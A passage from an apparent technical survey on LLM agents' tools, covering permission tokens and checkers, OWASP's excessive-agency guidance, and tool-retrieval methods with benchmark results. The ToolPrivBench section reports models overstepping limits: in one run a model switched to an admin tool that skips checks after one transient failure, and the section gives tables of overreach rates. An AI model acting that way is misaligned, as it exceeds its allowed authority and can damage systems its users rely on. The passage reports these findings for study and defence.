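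Other rules depend on the details of an action or on what else has happened. The company might want to block the deletion of any record that still receives traffic, or have a person approve every change to its email settings. A checker with typed calls can enforce the first rule by looking up the record's traffic and the second by looking at the record type, but neither condition can be encoded in an ordinary token.

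The right permissions can also change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs only to read that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. A token issued at the start of the session would normally cover both tasks and much more. Software that narrowed the permissions for each task would have to work out what the task required from the user's sentence, which Christodorescu and colleagues regard as an open research problem.

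The company would therefore do best with a token for the broad limits and a checker for the details. If it had time to set up only one before adding a shell, the token would be safer, because a checker can't limit the damage from a command it can't interpret.

### Do models choose more authority than they need?

A powerful tool would be less of a concern if models used it only when nothing else would work. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in fields such as healthcare, education and computer infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent has six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three have modest privileges, and three have more authority than the task needs. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the less privileged tools were sufficient.

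In one scenario, the agent has to enrol a student in a biology course. It can use one of three ordinary enrolment tools, such as `submit_advisor_enrollment`, or `admin_force_entry_tool`, which skips the usual checks. In one run, a small model tried an ordinary tool and was told that the service was briefly unavailable and to try again. It switched to `admin_force_entry_tool` without retrying or using either of the other two ordinary tools.

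Yang and colleagues gave each agent up to five turns and counted the scenarios in which it used a more privileged tool while a less privileged one remained untried. They report the results for five kinds of risk, which combine to give these overall rates:

| Model | Scenarios with unnecessary use of a more privileged tool |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
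| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |

Six of the eleven models overreached in more than 30% of the scenarios. The two small models did worst, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, overreached in a third of them. Nine models overreached more often on infrastructure tasks, the category closest to managing domain records, than they did overall.

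Temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a more privileged tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in another 13 after trying a single ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. The first call to every ordinary tool failed, while the more privileged tools always worked, so the rates in the table depend heavily on this design. Agents should overreach less often in a company whose ordinary tools are reliable. The results are more relevant to an outage, when many calls fail at once and an agent with administrator tools could do a lot of damage.

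ToolPrivBench measures privilege, which overlaps with generality but isn't the same. `admin_force_entry_tool` does one narrow job with too much authority. An interpreter in a sealed sandbox can run almost any code but may have no authority outside it. An open shell with an administrator's credentials is both general and highly privileged. The benchmark shows that many models will bypass the usual safeguards when the ordinary route fails, but it doesn't test how often a model would choose `execute` over `delete_dns_record`.

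Yang and colleagues instructed the models to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry before moving to a more powerful one. This lowered the rates, but the effect weakened after ordinary tools had failed. Training on scenarios that rewarded restraint was more effective. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios, with little change in its general abilities.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since enrolling a student is an acceptable request that the model has no reason to refuse. A developer who wants an agent to stay within narrow permissions needs to enforce them with software.

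### What OWASP advises

OWASP's guidance on "excessive agency" follows the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the authority its task needs. It advises developers to avoid open-ended "extensions" (OWASP's term for tools) where possible, such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL. If an application needs to write its output to a file, a shell tool could do that, but it could also run any other command. OWASP recommends building a tool that only writes files.

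Besides keeping tools narrow, the guidance tells developers to limit the permissions behind each tool, run it under the individual user's identity and have a person approve high-impact actions. The systems that receive the requests should check each one against security policy, so that authorization never depends on the model. OWASP says that logging and rate limits can reduce the damage but won't prevent it. For an agent with `execute`, a log of every script would therefore be a poor substitute for checking the requests that the scripts make.

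An earlier edition of OWASP's list gave the same advice about open-ended functions, and the 2026 edition keeps it, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Citadelo. Google's guidance for Android developers likewise recommends a tool that reads one kind of setting over one that can run any shell command.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in the 2026 edition, which was the first to base part of the ranking on recorded incidents. Citadelo reports that the 6,639 incidents detailed enough to classify counted for a quarter of the ranking, and expert opinion made up the rest. The higher rank is evidence that agents with too much authority cause real harm. It doesn't show how much of that harm came from general tools, because the category also includes narrow tools with excessive permissions and agents that act without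 approval.

Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, recommends using read-only tools instead of general connectors and having software enforce policy at a point between the model and other systems, Constantin (2026) reports on the technology news site The Next Web. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for a security company.

OWASP's phrase "where possible" leaves developers to decide when a narrow tool is practical. Writing one for saving files takes an afternoon, but writing and maintaining one for every endpoint in Cloudflare's interface is a much larger job. Cloudflare's request function follows the spirit of the advice if the host checks each request and the access token has narrow permissions. An unrestricted shell with an administrator's credentials is what OWASP warns against, even if its definition uses few tokens.

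## How does tool retrieval work, and how much does it help?

Tool retrieval lets a company keep its narrow tools without showing the model all of them. Software searches the catalogue and puts only the best matches on the model's visible list. The model can still make typed calls that a checker can read, and the definitions use far fewer tokens. But the model can't choose a tool that the search has missed.

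### From a request to a short list

Suppose the company moves the domain agent's three tools into a shared catalogue of 2,000. Before any agent uses the catalogue, software builds an index with one searchable entry for each tool. At PayPal, Saha and colleagues put the tool's name, its server, a description of each and all the arguments into the entry. In their format, the entry for `delete_dns_record` would look roughly like this:

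```text
Tool: delete_dns_record
Category: company_domains
Server Description: Reads and changes the company's DNS records
Description: Permanently deletes one DNS record from a zone.
Parameters:
- zone [string] (required): The zone that holds the record
- name [string] (required): The record's name within the zone
- record_type [string] (required): The kind of record to delete
```

When the engineer asks the agent to delete the old-shop record from the test zone, the software turns the request into a search query. The simplest query is the engineer's own sentence. The search scores every entry by how well it matches the query and returns the top *k*. With *k* set to 5, the result might be the three domain tools and two tools that delete other kinds of record. The model receives those five definitions in full and chooses among them as usual.

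A company has to keep its tool index up to date, because a search can't find tools added after the last update. PayPal's software checks for changed servers every 15 minutes and removes a server's tools from the index when the server stops responding.

### Matching words and matching meaning

Keyword ranking usually uses BM25, which scores each entry by the words it shares with the request. A rare word such as "DNS" counts for more than a common one such as "the", each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the score is adjusted for the entry's length. BM25 works well when a request contains the name of a tool or product, but it fails when the request and the entry use different words. In one test by Repantis and colleagues, the tools had names such as `reflect_notes`, which share few words with the requests they serve, and BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of the requests.

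An embedding model raised that to 60%. It converts each text into a long list of numbers (3,072 at PayPal), with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The software converts every index entry in advance, then converts each query when it arrives and looks for the closest entries. At PayPal, Saha and colleagues searched for a tool to send a Slack message to a channel. The company uses Microsoft Teams and none of its tool descriptions mention Slack, so BM25 found nothing, but the embedding search found `teams_send_message`.

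Embeddings can be enough to find a relevant tool in a small catalogue. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 140 requests and 121 tools. A relevant tool ranked first for 85.0% of the requests and in the top three for 97.1%. The search took less than a tenth of a second.

Larger systems often combine the two methods. PayPal and Alibaba Cloud both use reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each tool by its position in the two rankings rather than by its original scores. In PayPal's version, a tool's combined score is the sum of 1 ÷ (60 + position) over the rankings that include it. A tool that comes second by keywords and tenth by embeddings scores 1/62 + 1/70, or about 0.030. A tool that comes first in one ranking and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. To return five tools, PayPal takes the first 15 from each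 ranking, since a tool in tenth place would otherwise be dropped before the rankings are combined.

Li and colleagues compared four methods on 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools:

| Search method | Right tool among the first 15 |
|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 67.7% |
| Search model trained on ToolBench | 78.6% |
| Embeddings | 83.1% |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 98.2% |

On Alibaba Cloud's tools, embeddings alone missed the right tool for about one request in six, while embeddings combined with keyword search missed it for about one in 55. The names of cloud tools are full of product terms and resource types, which keyword search matches exactly but embeddings often miss. On ToolBench, where the descriptions are more generic, the combination beat embeddings by only two percentage points with 640 tools (97.5% against 95.5%). The search model trained on ToolBench was almost perfect there but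 did worse than ordinary embeddings on Alibaba Cloud's tools. A company should therefore test a search method on its own catalogue before trusting a benchmark score.

### Rewriting the request

Some requests are poor search queries. Alibaba Cloud's users sometimes type only an identifier, such as a server's code, which matches neither the words nor the meaning of any tool description. In one set of real traffic, the right tool was among the first 15 results for 80.8% of requests. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite the requests first, but this raised the figure only to 82.4%, because the model had no information about what type of resource each code referred to. Giving the model rules that link identifier patterns to resource types raised the figure to 99.5%. When another agent extracted the rules from the tool descriptions, the figure was 99.7%.

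Rewriting a request can also make a search worse. In the Apple study *Plan or Retrieve First?*, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) had a model invent definitions of useful tools for each request, then searched 46,984 ToolBench endpoints for real tools that resembled them. A ToolBench tool can bundle several endpoints. For requests that one tool could handle, searching with the user's own words found 37.2% of the needed endpoints in the first five results, compared with 28.9% for the invented definitions. The invented definitions did better on requests that needed several tools.

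One user asked for programming memes from Reddit, and the catalogue had a tool called Programming Memes Reddit. The model rewrote the request as an invented tool name, `reddit_api_client`, which left out the most useful words, "programming" and "memes", and the search missed the tool. Many of ToolBench's requests contain a tool's name. Rewriting would probably do less harm to requests from employees who don't know what their company's tools are called.

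Inventing definitions also takes another pass through the model and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest searching with the original request first and rewriting it only if the best match has a low score. They haven't tested this, but it would avoid the extra computation for requests that are already clear.

### Letting the model search

An application can also give the model a search tool and let it decide when to use it. In Anthropic's version, the developer submits the whole catalogue but marks most tools with `defer_loading: true`, which keeps their definitions out of the context window until Claude searches for them. Claude starts with the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer did not defer. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded.

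To delete the old-shop record, Claude might search for "delete DNS record". The search returns references to the best matches, and Anthropic's software expands them into full definitions. Claude then calls `delete_dns_record` with its usual arguments. The developer can choose to search with BM25, regular expressions, or a custom method such as embeddings. The deferred definitions are never in the initial prompt, so prompt caching still works.

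In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software kit for building agents, tool search is on by default and handles up to 10,000 tools. Each search loads up to five tools, which stay available until the kit condenses that part of the conversation. Each search also requires an extra call to the model, and Anthropic says that loading all the tools is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten.

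Other agents work in similar ways. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default and searches them with BM25. Another agent, Hermes, loads all its tool definitions until those from MCP servers and plug-ins would exceed 10% of the context window. It then replaces them with three tools, one to search the catalogue, one to describe a tool and one to call it.

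PayPal's agents also use a general wrapper to call the tools they find. The model's tool list contains only `tool_search` and `execute_tool`, and the model calls any other tool by passing the tool's name, server and arguments to `execute_tool`. This works in any MCP client without changes, and Saha and colleagues tested it in six. But the outer call is always named `execute_tool`, so a checker has to read the call's contents to apply a rule about deletions. That is much easier than reading a script, because the tool's name and arguments are in separate fields. With Anthropic's method, the domain agent's original rule works unchanged.

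A model that runs its own searches can try different words if the first results are poor, but it first has to suspect that a suitable tool exists. Anthropic advises developers to list the available categories of tools in the system prompt, and PayPal puts such a list in the description of `tool_search`.

Some models are better at searching for tools than others. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), models used a simple keyword search to find tools in a catalogue of 511. The three strongest models found about 87% or 88% of the tools used in the reference solutions, while the weaker GLM 4.6V found 70%. Weaker models have the most to gain from a short list of tools, but the application may have to do the searching for them.

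With tool retrieval, a poor description can keep the search from finding a tool, and can also confuse the model if the search does find it. Anthropic contrasts `query_db_orders`, whose description is just "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description mentions dates, order status, payment and shipping. A request about a late delivery is much more likely to match the second.

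### How many tools to show

For a task that needs one tool, the chance of a correct call is the product of three probabilities:

success = P(tool is shown) × P(tool is chosen, given that it is shown) × P(arguments are right, given that choice)

A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it usually makes the model less likely to pick that tool when it is listed. Repantis and colleagues measured both probabilities on 120 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, with a catalogue of 370 tools. They ranked the tools with BM25, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one tool from each list.

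| Tools shown | Right tool shown | Right tool chosen when shown | Right tool shown and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

With one tool on the list, Claude couldn't choose wrongly, but the search missed the right tool for 35% of requests. Listing five tools raised the probability that the right tool was on the list by about 30%. It lowered the probability that Claude then chose that tool by 13%, but the overall success rate still rose. A longer list is worth having as long as the product of these two probabilities increases.

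Repantis and colleagues didn't test whether the model filled in tool arguments correctly. If it did so 90% of the time, the best result in the table would drop from 73.3% to about 66%. No change to the length of the list would make up for that, so a team with this result might gain more by improving its argument descriptions.

The middle row comes from a small program that sets the length of the tool list separately for each request. It goes down the ranked list one tool at a time, using the match scores so far to determine whether to stop or add another. Repantis and colleagues trained it with a reward that was larger for shorter lists containing the right tool, and zero if the tool was missing. The program can stop early if one match clearly stands out, and continue if several have similar scores.

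In a test on ToolBench, a retriever that varied the number of tools it showed listed an average of 2.5 when the right one ranked first and 6.9 when it ranked below 20th. When the right tool ranked between 6th and 20th, the retriever included it 16.7% of the time, while a fixed list of the top five would always miss it. Overall, though, the variable list included the right tool for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the fixed list.

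With Claude, the variable list produced better choices but slightly fewer successes, 86 out of 120 compared with 88 for the fixed list, a difference too small to matter. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, the fixed list was ahead by 14 successes to 11. Claude chose more accurately from the variable list when it contained the right tool, but for more than a third of these requests the program had ended the list too early to include it. The main benefit of the variable list here was a shorter prompt.

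The best *k* also depends on the catalogue. Li and colleagues tried eight values on their 3,616 tools and did best with 15, at 81.4%. With only five, the search missed more of the right tools, and overall success fell to 75.7%. With 50, the search found hardly any more of the right tools than with 15, and the model chose slightly less accurately, so overall success was about 80%. Going from 15 to 50 therefore makes little difference to accuracy but adds many tokens to the prompt, because Alibaba Cloud's tool definitions are so long.

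PayPal and Anthropic both return five tools by default. That seems a sensible starting point if the search usually ranks the right tool near the top. A developer can check by measuring, at several list lengths, how often the search returns the right tool and how often the model chooses it when it is in the list. If the right tool is often missing, the list is too short or the search is poor. If it is there but the model often chooses another, clearer descriptions or a shorter list may help.

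### Does a chance-corrected score predict accuracy?

A search can look good just because it returns many results. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collection of 11,314 documents in which about 572 are relevant to each query. If 100 documents are picked at random, at least one will be relevant about 99% of the time. A search that returns 100 documents and always includes a relevant one is therefore hardly better than chance.

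They propose a score called bits over random:

bits over random = log₂(observed success rate ÷ success rate of a random list of the same length)

A score of zero means the search does no better than chance, and each additional bit means it does twice as well. If only one tool is right, a random list of *K* tools from a catalogue of *N* includes it with probability *K*/*N*. In the test with Claude, a random list of five from 370 tools would include the right one 1.35% of the time. The search's list included it 84.2% of the time, about 62 times as often, which gives a score of 6.0 bits. The reward for the variable-length program is based on the same idea.

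The score would be useful to developers if it predicted how well the model performs with a list. Applying the formula to the results from both teams gives the following (the figure for the variable list uses its average length):

| Catalogue | Tools shown | Bits over random | Right tool chosen when shown | Right tool shown and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 leaderboard tools | 1 | 7.9 | 100% | 65.0% |
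| 370 leaderboard tools | 2.2 on average | 7.0 | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 370 leaderboard tools | 5 | 6.0 | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| 3,616 cloud tools | 5 | 9.3 | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| 3,616 cloud tools | 15 | 7.9 | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 3,616 cloud tools | 50 | 6.2 | 81.0% | 80.0% |

Within each catalogue, the model chooses more accurately from lists with higher scores. But a developer who chose the list length by this score would show one tool from the first catalogue and five from the second, and those lengths have the lowest overall success in the table for their catalogues. The score's agreement with the model's accuracy isn't strong evidence for the score, because ranking the lists by the number of tools shown would give the same order.

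Repantis and colleagues also use the score to explain why agents struggle when they see every tool. They suppose that four tools in Anthropic's set of 58 are useful for a task. Even a perfect search could then score only about 1.7 bits with five tools shown, 0.28 with 20, and zero with all 58. They argue that this loss of selectivity predicts the wrong choices Anthropic reports.

However, the score is always zero when the list contains the whole catalogue, because a random list of that length would also contain every tool. A full list of 15 tools and a full list of 640 would therefore both score zero, although the model that Li and colleagues tested on ToolBench did much worse with the longer list. The score measures how much the search has narrowed the catalogue, not how hard the remaining list is for a model to use.

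*The 99% Success Paradox* tested a language model only with documents, not tools. When the model received 100 documents instead of 10, its accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each setting had only 50 questions, and the tenfold increase in text could explain the fall without any reference to chance. The score still helps developers avoid overrating a search that returns half the catalogue, but they should choose the list length by measuring success directly.

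### Gains in accuracy and cost

The best-known early result is from Gan and Sun (2025), who reported that retrieval raised accuracy from 13.62% to 43.13%. Their search picked one server for each question and, as *MCP-Zero* (2025) points out, gave the model all of that server's tools. Accuracy therefore couldn't exceed the share of questions for which the search ranked a suitable server first. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and details of the test are unexplained.

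Anthropic published results for two models on large tool libraries:

| Model | Accuracy with all tools loaded | Accuracy with tool search | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 42% |

Tool search raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and the older model's by 25, but Opus 4.5 started with far fewer errors. Tool search eliminated about two-fifths of Opus 4.5's errors and nearly half of the older model's. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or tools it used, so the difference between those shares may not be meaningful.

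In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search reduced the number of tokens in context before work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. The company calls this an 85% reduction, although its totals give 89%.

OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a test on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of work with MCP tools, with 36 servers connected. When GPT-5.4 received a short list of the available tools and looked up full definitions as needed, it used 47% fewer tokens than with every definition loaded and was equally accurate. OpenAI reports a score of 67.2% on MCP Atlas, so the model had room to improve, and loading every definition probably didn't cause most of its mistakes. Similarly, in Rai's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B did no better with about three selected tools than with all 42.

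Retrieval can still make newer models more accurate. Qwen3.6-plus, the 2026 model that Li and colleagues tested, chose the right ToolBench tool 78.2% of the time when it saw all 640 tools. When it saw only the first 15 results from a search of 480 tools, its success rate was 94.4% across all cases, including those where the search missed the right tool. If accuracy fell at a steady rate between 15 and 640 tools, the 160-tool difference between the catalogues would account for only about 3.6 of the 16 points between the two results. The benefit of retrieval seems to depend on both the model and the length of the list it would otherwise have to read.

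The full list of Alibaba Cloud's 3,616 tools didn't fit in the model's context window, so the useful comparison is between search methods. The model chose the right tool 81.6% of the time with combined search and 72.1% with embeddings alone. Dividing these figures by how often the right tool was shown gives the model's accuracy when that tool was available, which was about 83% with combined search and 87% with embeddings. Combined search did better overall because it found the right tool much more often. The model may have chosen less accurately from its results because the additional requests were harder, and because the closer matches included more plausible wrong tools.

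Retrieval shortens the list of tools but tends to leave the distractors that cause the most trouble, which are those similar to the correct tool. For example, a search for a way to delete a DNS record removes the calendar and payroll tools but keeps other tools for deleting things. In one of PayPal's tests, a request to schedule a meeting and send invitations returned five calendar tools, with `respond_to_meeting` ranked first and the correct tool, `create_event`, second. *$\Delta\tau$-Bench* (2026) found that Codex with GPT-5.5 retrieved 90.36% of the relevant tools, but only 19.90% of the tools it retrieved were relevant.

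PayPal's published results cover only the search, not whether agents choose better tools or finish more tasks. Saha and colleagues tested 49 requests, 45 of which had a suitable tool in the catalogue. For 95.6% of those 45, the search put a suitable tool in the first five results. Their overall figure of 84.8% for how often the top result was right can't be correct, because they report 84.6% for the original requests and 75.6% for a larger, harder set added later, which combine to about 78%.

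The saving in tokens is much clearer. PayPal's agents used to start each conversation with 140,200 tokens of tool definitions and now start with about 1,300. Each search for five tools adds about 2,500, so the total after one search is still about 97% lower than before. On one day, agents made 1,926 searches and completed 8,694 tool calls through `execute_tool`, or between four and five calls per search, so the tokens used by a search are often spread over several calls.

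## When does retrieval miss the tools a task needs?

Many jobs need several tools, and the request may mention only one of them. When the engineer asks the agent to delete the old-shop record, the request clearly matches `delete_dns_record`. But the agent first has to list the zone's records to find the record's type, and a search on the engineer's words could easily rank other deletion tools above `list_dns_records`.

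### The chance of finding a whole set

Suppose a task needs four tools, and the search finds each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so nearly one task in five starts with a tool missing. Recall at *k*, the share of the needed tools that appear in the first *k* results, still averages 95%. Completeness at *k* is a stricter measure that counts a search as successful only if every needed tool appears in those results.

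Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in the project tracker Linear and then edit it. If the tool search returns only the editing tool, recall is 50%, but the agent can't do the job. Such chains are common. Arcade, the gateway company where they work, has 1,181 tools in its own toolkits, and 504 of them need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

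Misses aren't really independent. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured both scores on ToolRet, a public set of 7,961 requests. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of the Apple study.) The table gives the results for one embedding model, and the last column applies the formula above to that model's recall.

| Tools needed | Needed tools in the first ten results | Whole set in the first ten | Whole set, if misses were independent |
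|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 42.6% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| 4 or more | 45.9% | 12.9% | 4.4% or less |

The search found complete tool sets more often than the formula predicts because its misses tended to fall on the same requests. It still found only about one in eight of the largest sets. Its overall completeness was higher, at 50.7%, because more than half of the requests need a single tool.

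### What a complete set costs

Zhang also compared several kinds of search on two harder collections. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and its 345 requests need a median of six operations each from a catalogue of 456. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from real MCP servers. The table shows how often the first 16 results contained everything a request needed.

| Search method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Calls to a model per request |
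|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Embeddings (better of two models) | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 |
| Splitting the request into parts | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
| Choosing a server, then a tool (MCP-Zero) | 0.0% | 24.3% | 1 |
| Following a graph of tool dependencies | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 |
| Letting a model explore the catalogue (AnyTool) | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 |
| Training on sample requests (COLT) | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

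COLT learns which tools belong together, but it needs 75 to 90 example requests from the same catalogue, each labelled with the right tools. AnyTool needs no examples, but it takes about five minutes per request, and on AppWorld it used about 100,000 tokens, more than the 65,000 in all of AppWorld's tool definitions. A developer with a catalogue of that size could show the model all the definitions instead.

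The two methods also fail differently. AnyTool usually finds the operation the request names, then stops before collecting the ones that supply its inputs. This was the main cause of 162 of its 241 incomplete AppWorld searches. COLT ranks 58% of its missing operations between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would recover many of them.

To test whether completeness matters, Zhang gave an agent COLT's first 16 results for each of 60 AppWorld tasks, with no way to search again. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete and on 2 of the other 39. Those 39 may have been harder, but the same agent succeeded on 26 of them when it had exactly the operations it needed.

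An agent that can run its own searches may do much better. In tests by Partee and colleagues, the agent could describe several steps in one search and receive five tools for each step. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions (93%). However, these sessions repeated 30 workflows and searched only 100 tools, a small part of Arcade's catalogue of about 8,200. On ToolRet, which has more than 44,000 tools, the same system returned every required tool in the first ten results for 45.2% of requests.

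Better ranking would have fixed very few of the failures in those sessions. The first searches missed 24 required calls, and Partee and colleagues attribute only one of those misses to ranking. Ten of the tools appeared in later searches, when the agent asked about a step it had left out, and 13 never appeared in any search. Searching again also adds input tokens. Sessions with one search typically used 28% fewer input tokens than sessions with a fixed list of all 100 tools, while those with three searches used 32% more.

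### Using the steps already taken

The calls an agent has already made can show what it needs next. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, a Microsoft study, store the call sequences from past successful runs as a tree. If an agent has just identified a customer and opened an order, the software finds that point in the tree and considers the tools that came next in earlier runs. It ranks each one with this formula:

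score = [(1 − *w*) × *L* + *w* × *P*] ÷ *T*

*P* is the logarithm of how often past runs went on to that tool. *L* is the logarithm of a measure of how closely the current conversation resembles the ones in those runs. The software learns from past runs to set *w* and *T* at each step. *T* divides every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order. On the main test, *w* averaged 0.019, so the ranking depended mostly on similar conversations and very little on how common a tool was.

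The main test mixed retail and telecoms tasks and included 128 tools, many of which the team had deliberately made easy to confuse. Given five tools, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% when given all 128, and used 80% fewer input tokens. Two other models also did better with TRACER, while Grok-4 did 0.3 points worse, a difference well within the variation between test runs.

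These scores come from a protocol that replaces each wrong choice with the right one before the next step. Without those corrections, GPT-5.4 with TRACER completed 58.3% of tasks at best, while seeing 23% of the tools, compared with 58.2% with the full list. It did worse than with the full list at 8 of the 12 settings tested. One wrong call can take an agent to a point that no past run reached, and TRACER then has to search the tool descriptions. A catalogue with no recorded runs has the same problem at every step. Kher and colleagues suggest showing the full list whenever this happens, which they estimate would keep 84% of the token savings.

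The full list also did better than TRACER's short list for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 on a banking test with 103 tools, where two tools accounted for half of all calls. Agents in this test rely on general tools such as `kb_search`, which searches the bank's documents, and `grep`, which finds matching text. An agent might need either at almost any point, so its earlier steps are little help in predicting when. TRACER can therefore leave such a tool off its short list.

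Kher and colleagues added three widely used tools to every retrieved list. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the banking test by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 still scored about three points lower than it did with the full list, and Grok-4 about two points lower, but the other two models now scored higher than they did with the full list. On the retail and telecoms tasks, the same change made GPT-5.4 slightly less accurate because the added tools were mostly distractors there.

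### Two kinds of miss, and when to skip the search

*Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that retrieves 15 to 25 candidate tools and has a small model rank them. On 7,278 tools, about 70% of the system's misses happened because the right tool was not among the candidates. One request was for a way to analyse the emotions of a Russian telecoms company's customers over the phone. The right tool was a Russian speech-emotion model, but its name shared no words with the request, and the system returned a general customer-satisfaction scorer instead.

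In another case, the error came from the ranking model rather than the search. A user asked to list running "code-sandbox-mcp containers", naming the right server exactly. The search placed that server third, but the ranking model moved a generic Docker tool above it, apparently because the request mentioned running containers.

With a small enough catalogue, a developer can avoid the first kind of miss by showing the model every tool. When Sorathiya and colleagues gave the model all 332 AppWorld tools, it picked a right one 76.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the search system. With ten tools from ToolRet, the full list scored 85% and search scored 81%. With 7,278 tools, the full list scored 12% and search 39%, but the full list no longer fitted in the prompt, and the software had cut 4,023 tools in alphabetical order without warning. Many of the full list's failures therefore occurred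 because the right tool was missing from the prompt, not because the model had too many to choose from.

The team reports that search overtakes the full list at around 500 tools for Amazon's Nova Micro, the small model it used. But an appendix shows search leading by 7 to 17 points from 50 to 1,000 tools, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 500. Either way, the threshold would depend on the model and the length of the tool definitions.

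### Trying several tools before choosing

Sometimes the descriptions don't show which tool is right, and the agent has to try a few. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) presents BRIA, a method for doing this without filling the context window with failed attempts. When two or more candidates might meet the same need, BRIA starts a separate branch for each. Each branch receives the task and the results so far, but not the other branches' work, and can search for more tools and run them. The agent then compares the results and chooses one, several or none to keep in its later context.

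In one task, a user asked for the title and price of a video game bought on a certain date but didn't say where the records were. BRIA opened one branch for a movie database, which had nothing relevant, and another for a store database, which had the purchase. An agent using MCP-Zero searched one place at a time, found a purchase record with no game title, and stopped searching.

BRIA also searches again whenever the agent lacks a tool for the next step. In one request, a user asked when a customer's refund was completed and gave only a shipment number and a name. The agent had to go from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the finance record and the refund time. The later tools have little in common with the wording of the request, so BRIA searches for each one by describing what the agent has and what it needs, such as a tool that turns a return audit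 ID into a refund transaction ID.

Mazhar and colleagues tested BRIA on a catalogue of 1,897 tools. The table shows the share of 75 long retail tasks that each model completed.

| Tools available | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 results of one search | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First 500 results of one search | 18.7% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| Repeated searches (MCP-Zero) | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
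| BRIA | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

BRIA did at least as well as MCP-Zero with less than half the input tokens, though its lead with GPT-6 Luna is only three tasks. All three agents could do most or all of the tasks when given the right tools (last row), but none reached 40% when it had to find them.

Choosing between branches doesn't explain BRIA's results on these tasks. When the team automatically kept the results of every branch, two models' scores didn't change and GPT-6 Luna's rose slightly. On a second benchmark, MCP-Atlas, choosing between branches added two to seven points.

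Branches can use only tools that read data, because even a trial call to a tool that changes data would change it. The domain agent could use BRIA to find which zone holds a record, but not to test which of two deletion tools works.

### When providers add or edit tools

Search ranks tools by text that their providers write, so a new or edited entry can change what an agent does even if the agent's developer changes nothing. When Sorathiya and colleagues tested their system with 1,000 tools, it ranked a right tool first for 8.5% of requests when entries contained only names, 68.5% when they also had the first sentence of the description, and 72.0% with the full description. A provider who adds one good sentence could therefore take many calls away from a competitor with a neglected entry. Some providers may also write misleading entries to attract calls. The researchers advise operators to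 keep old versions of entries and monitor which tools the search ranks highly.

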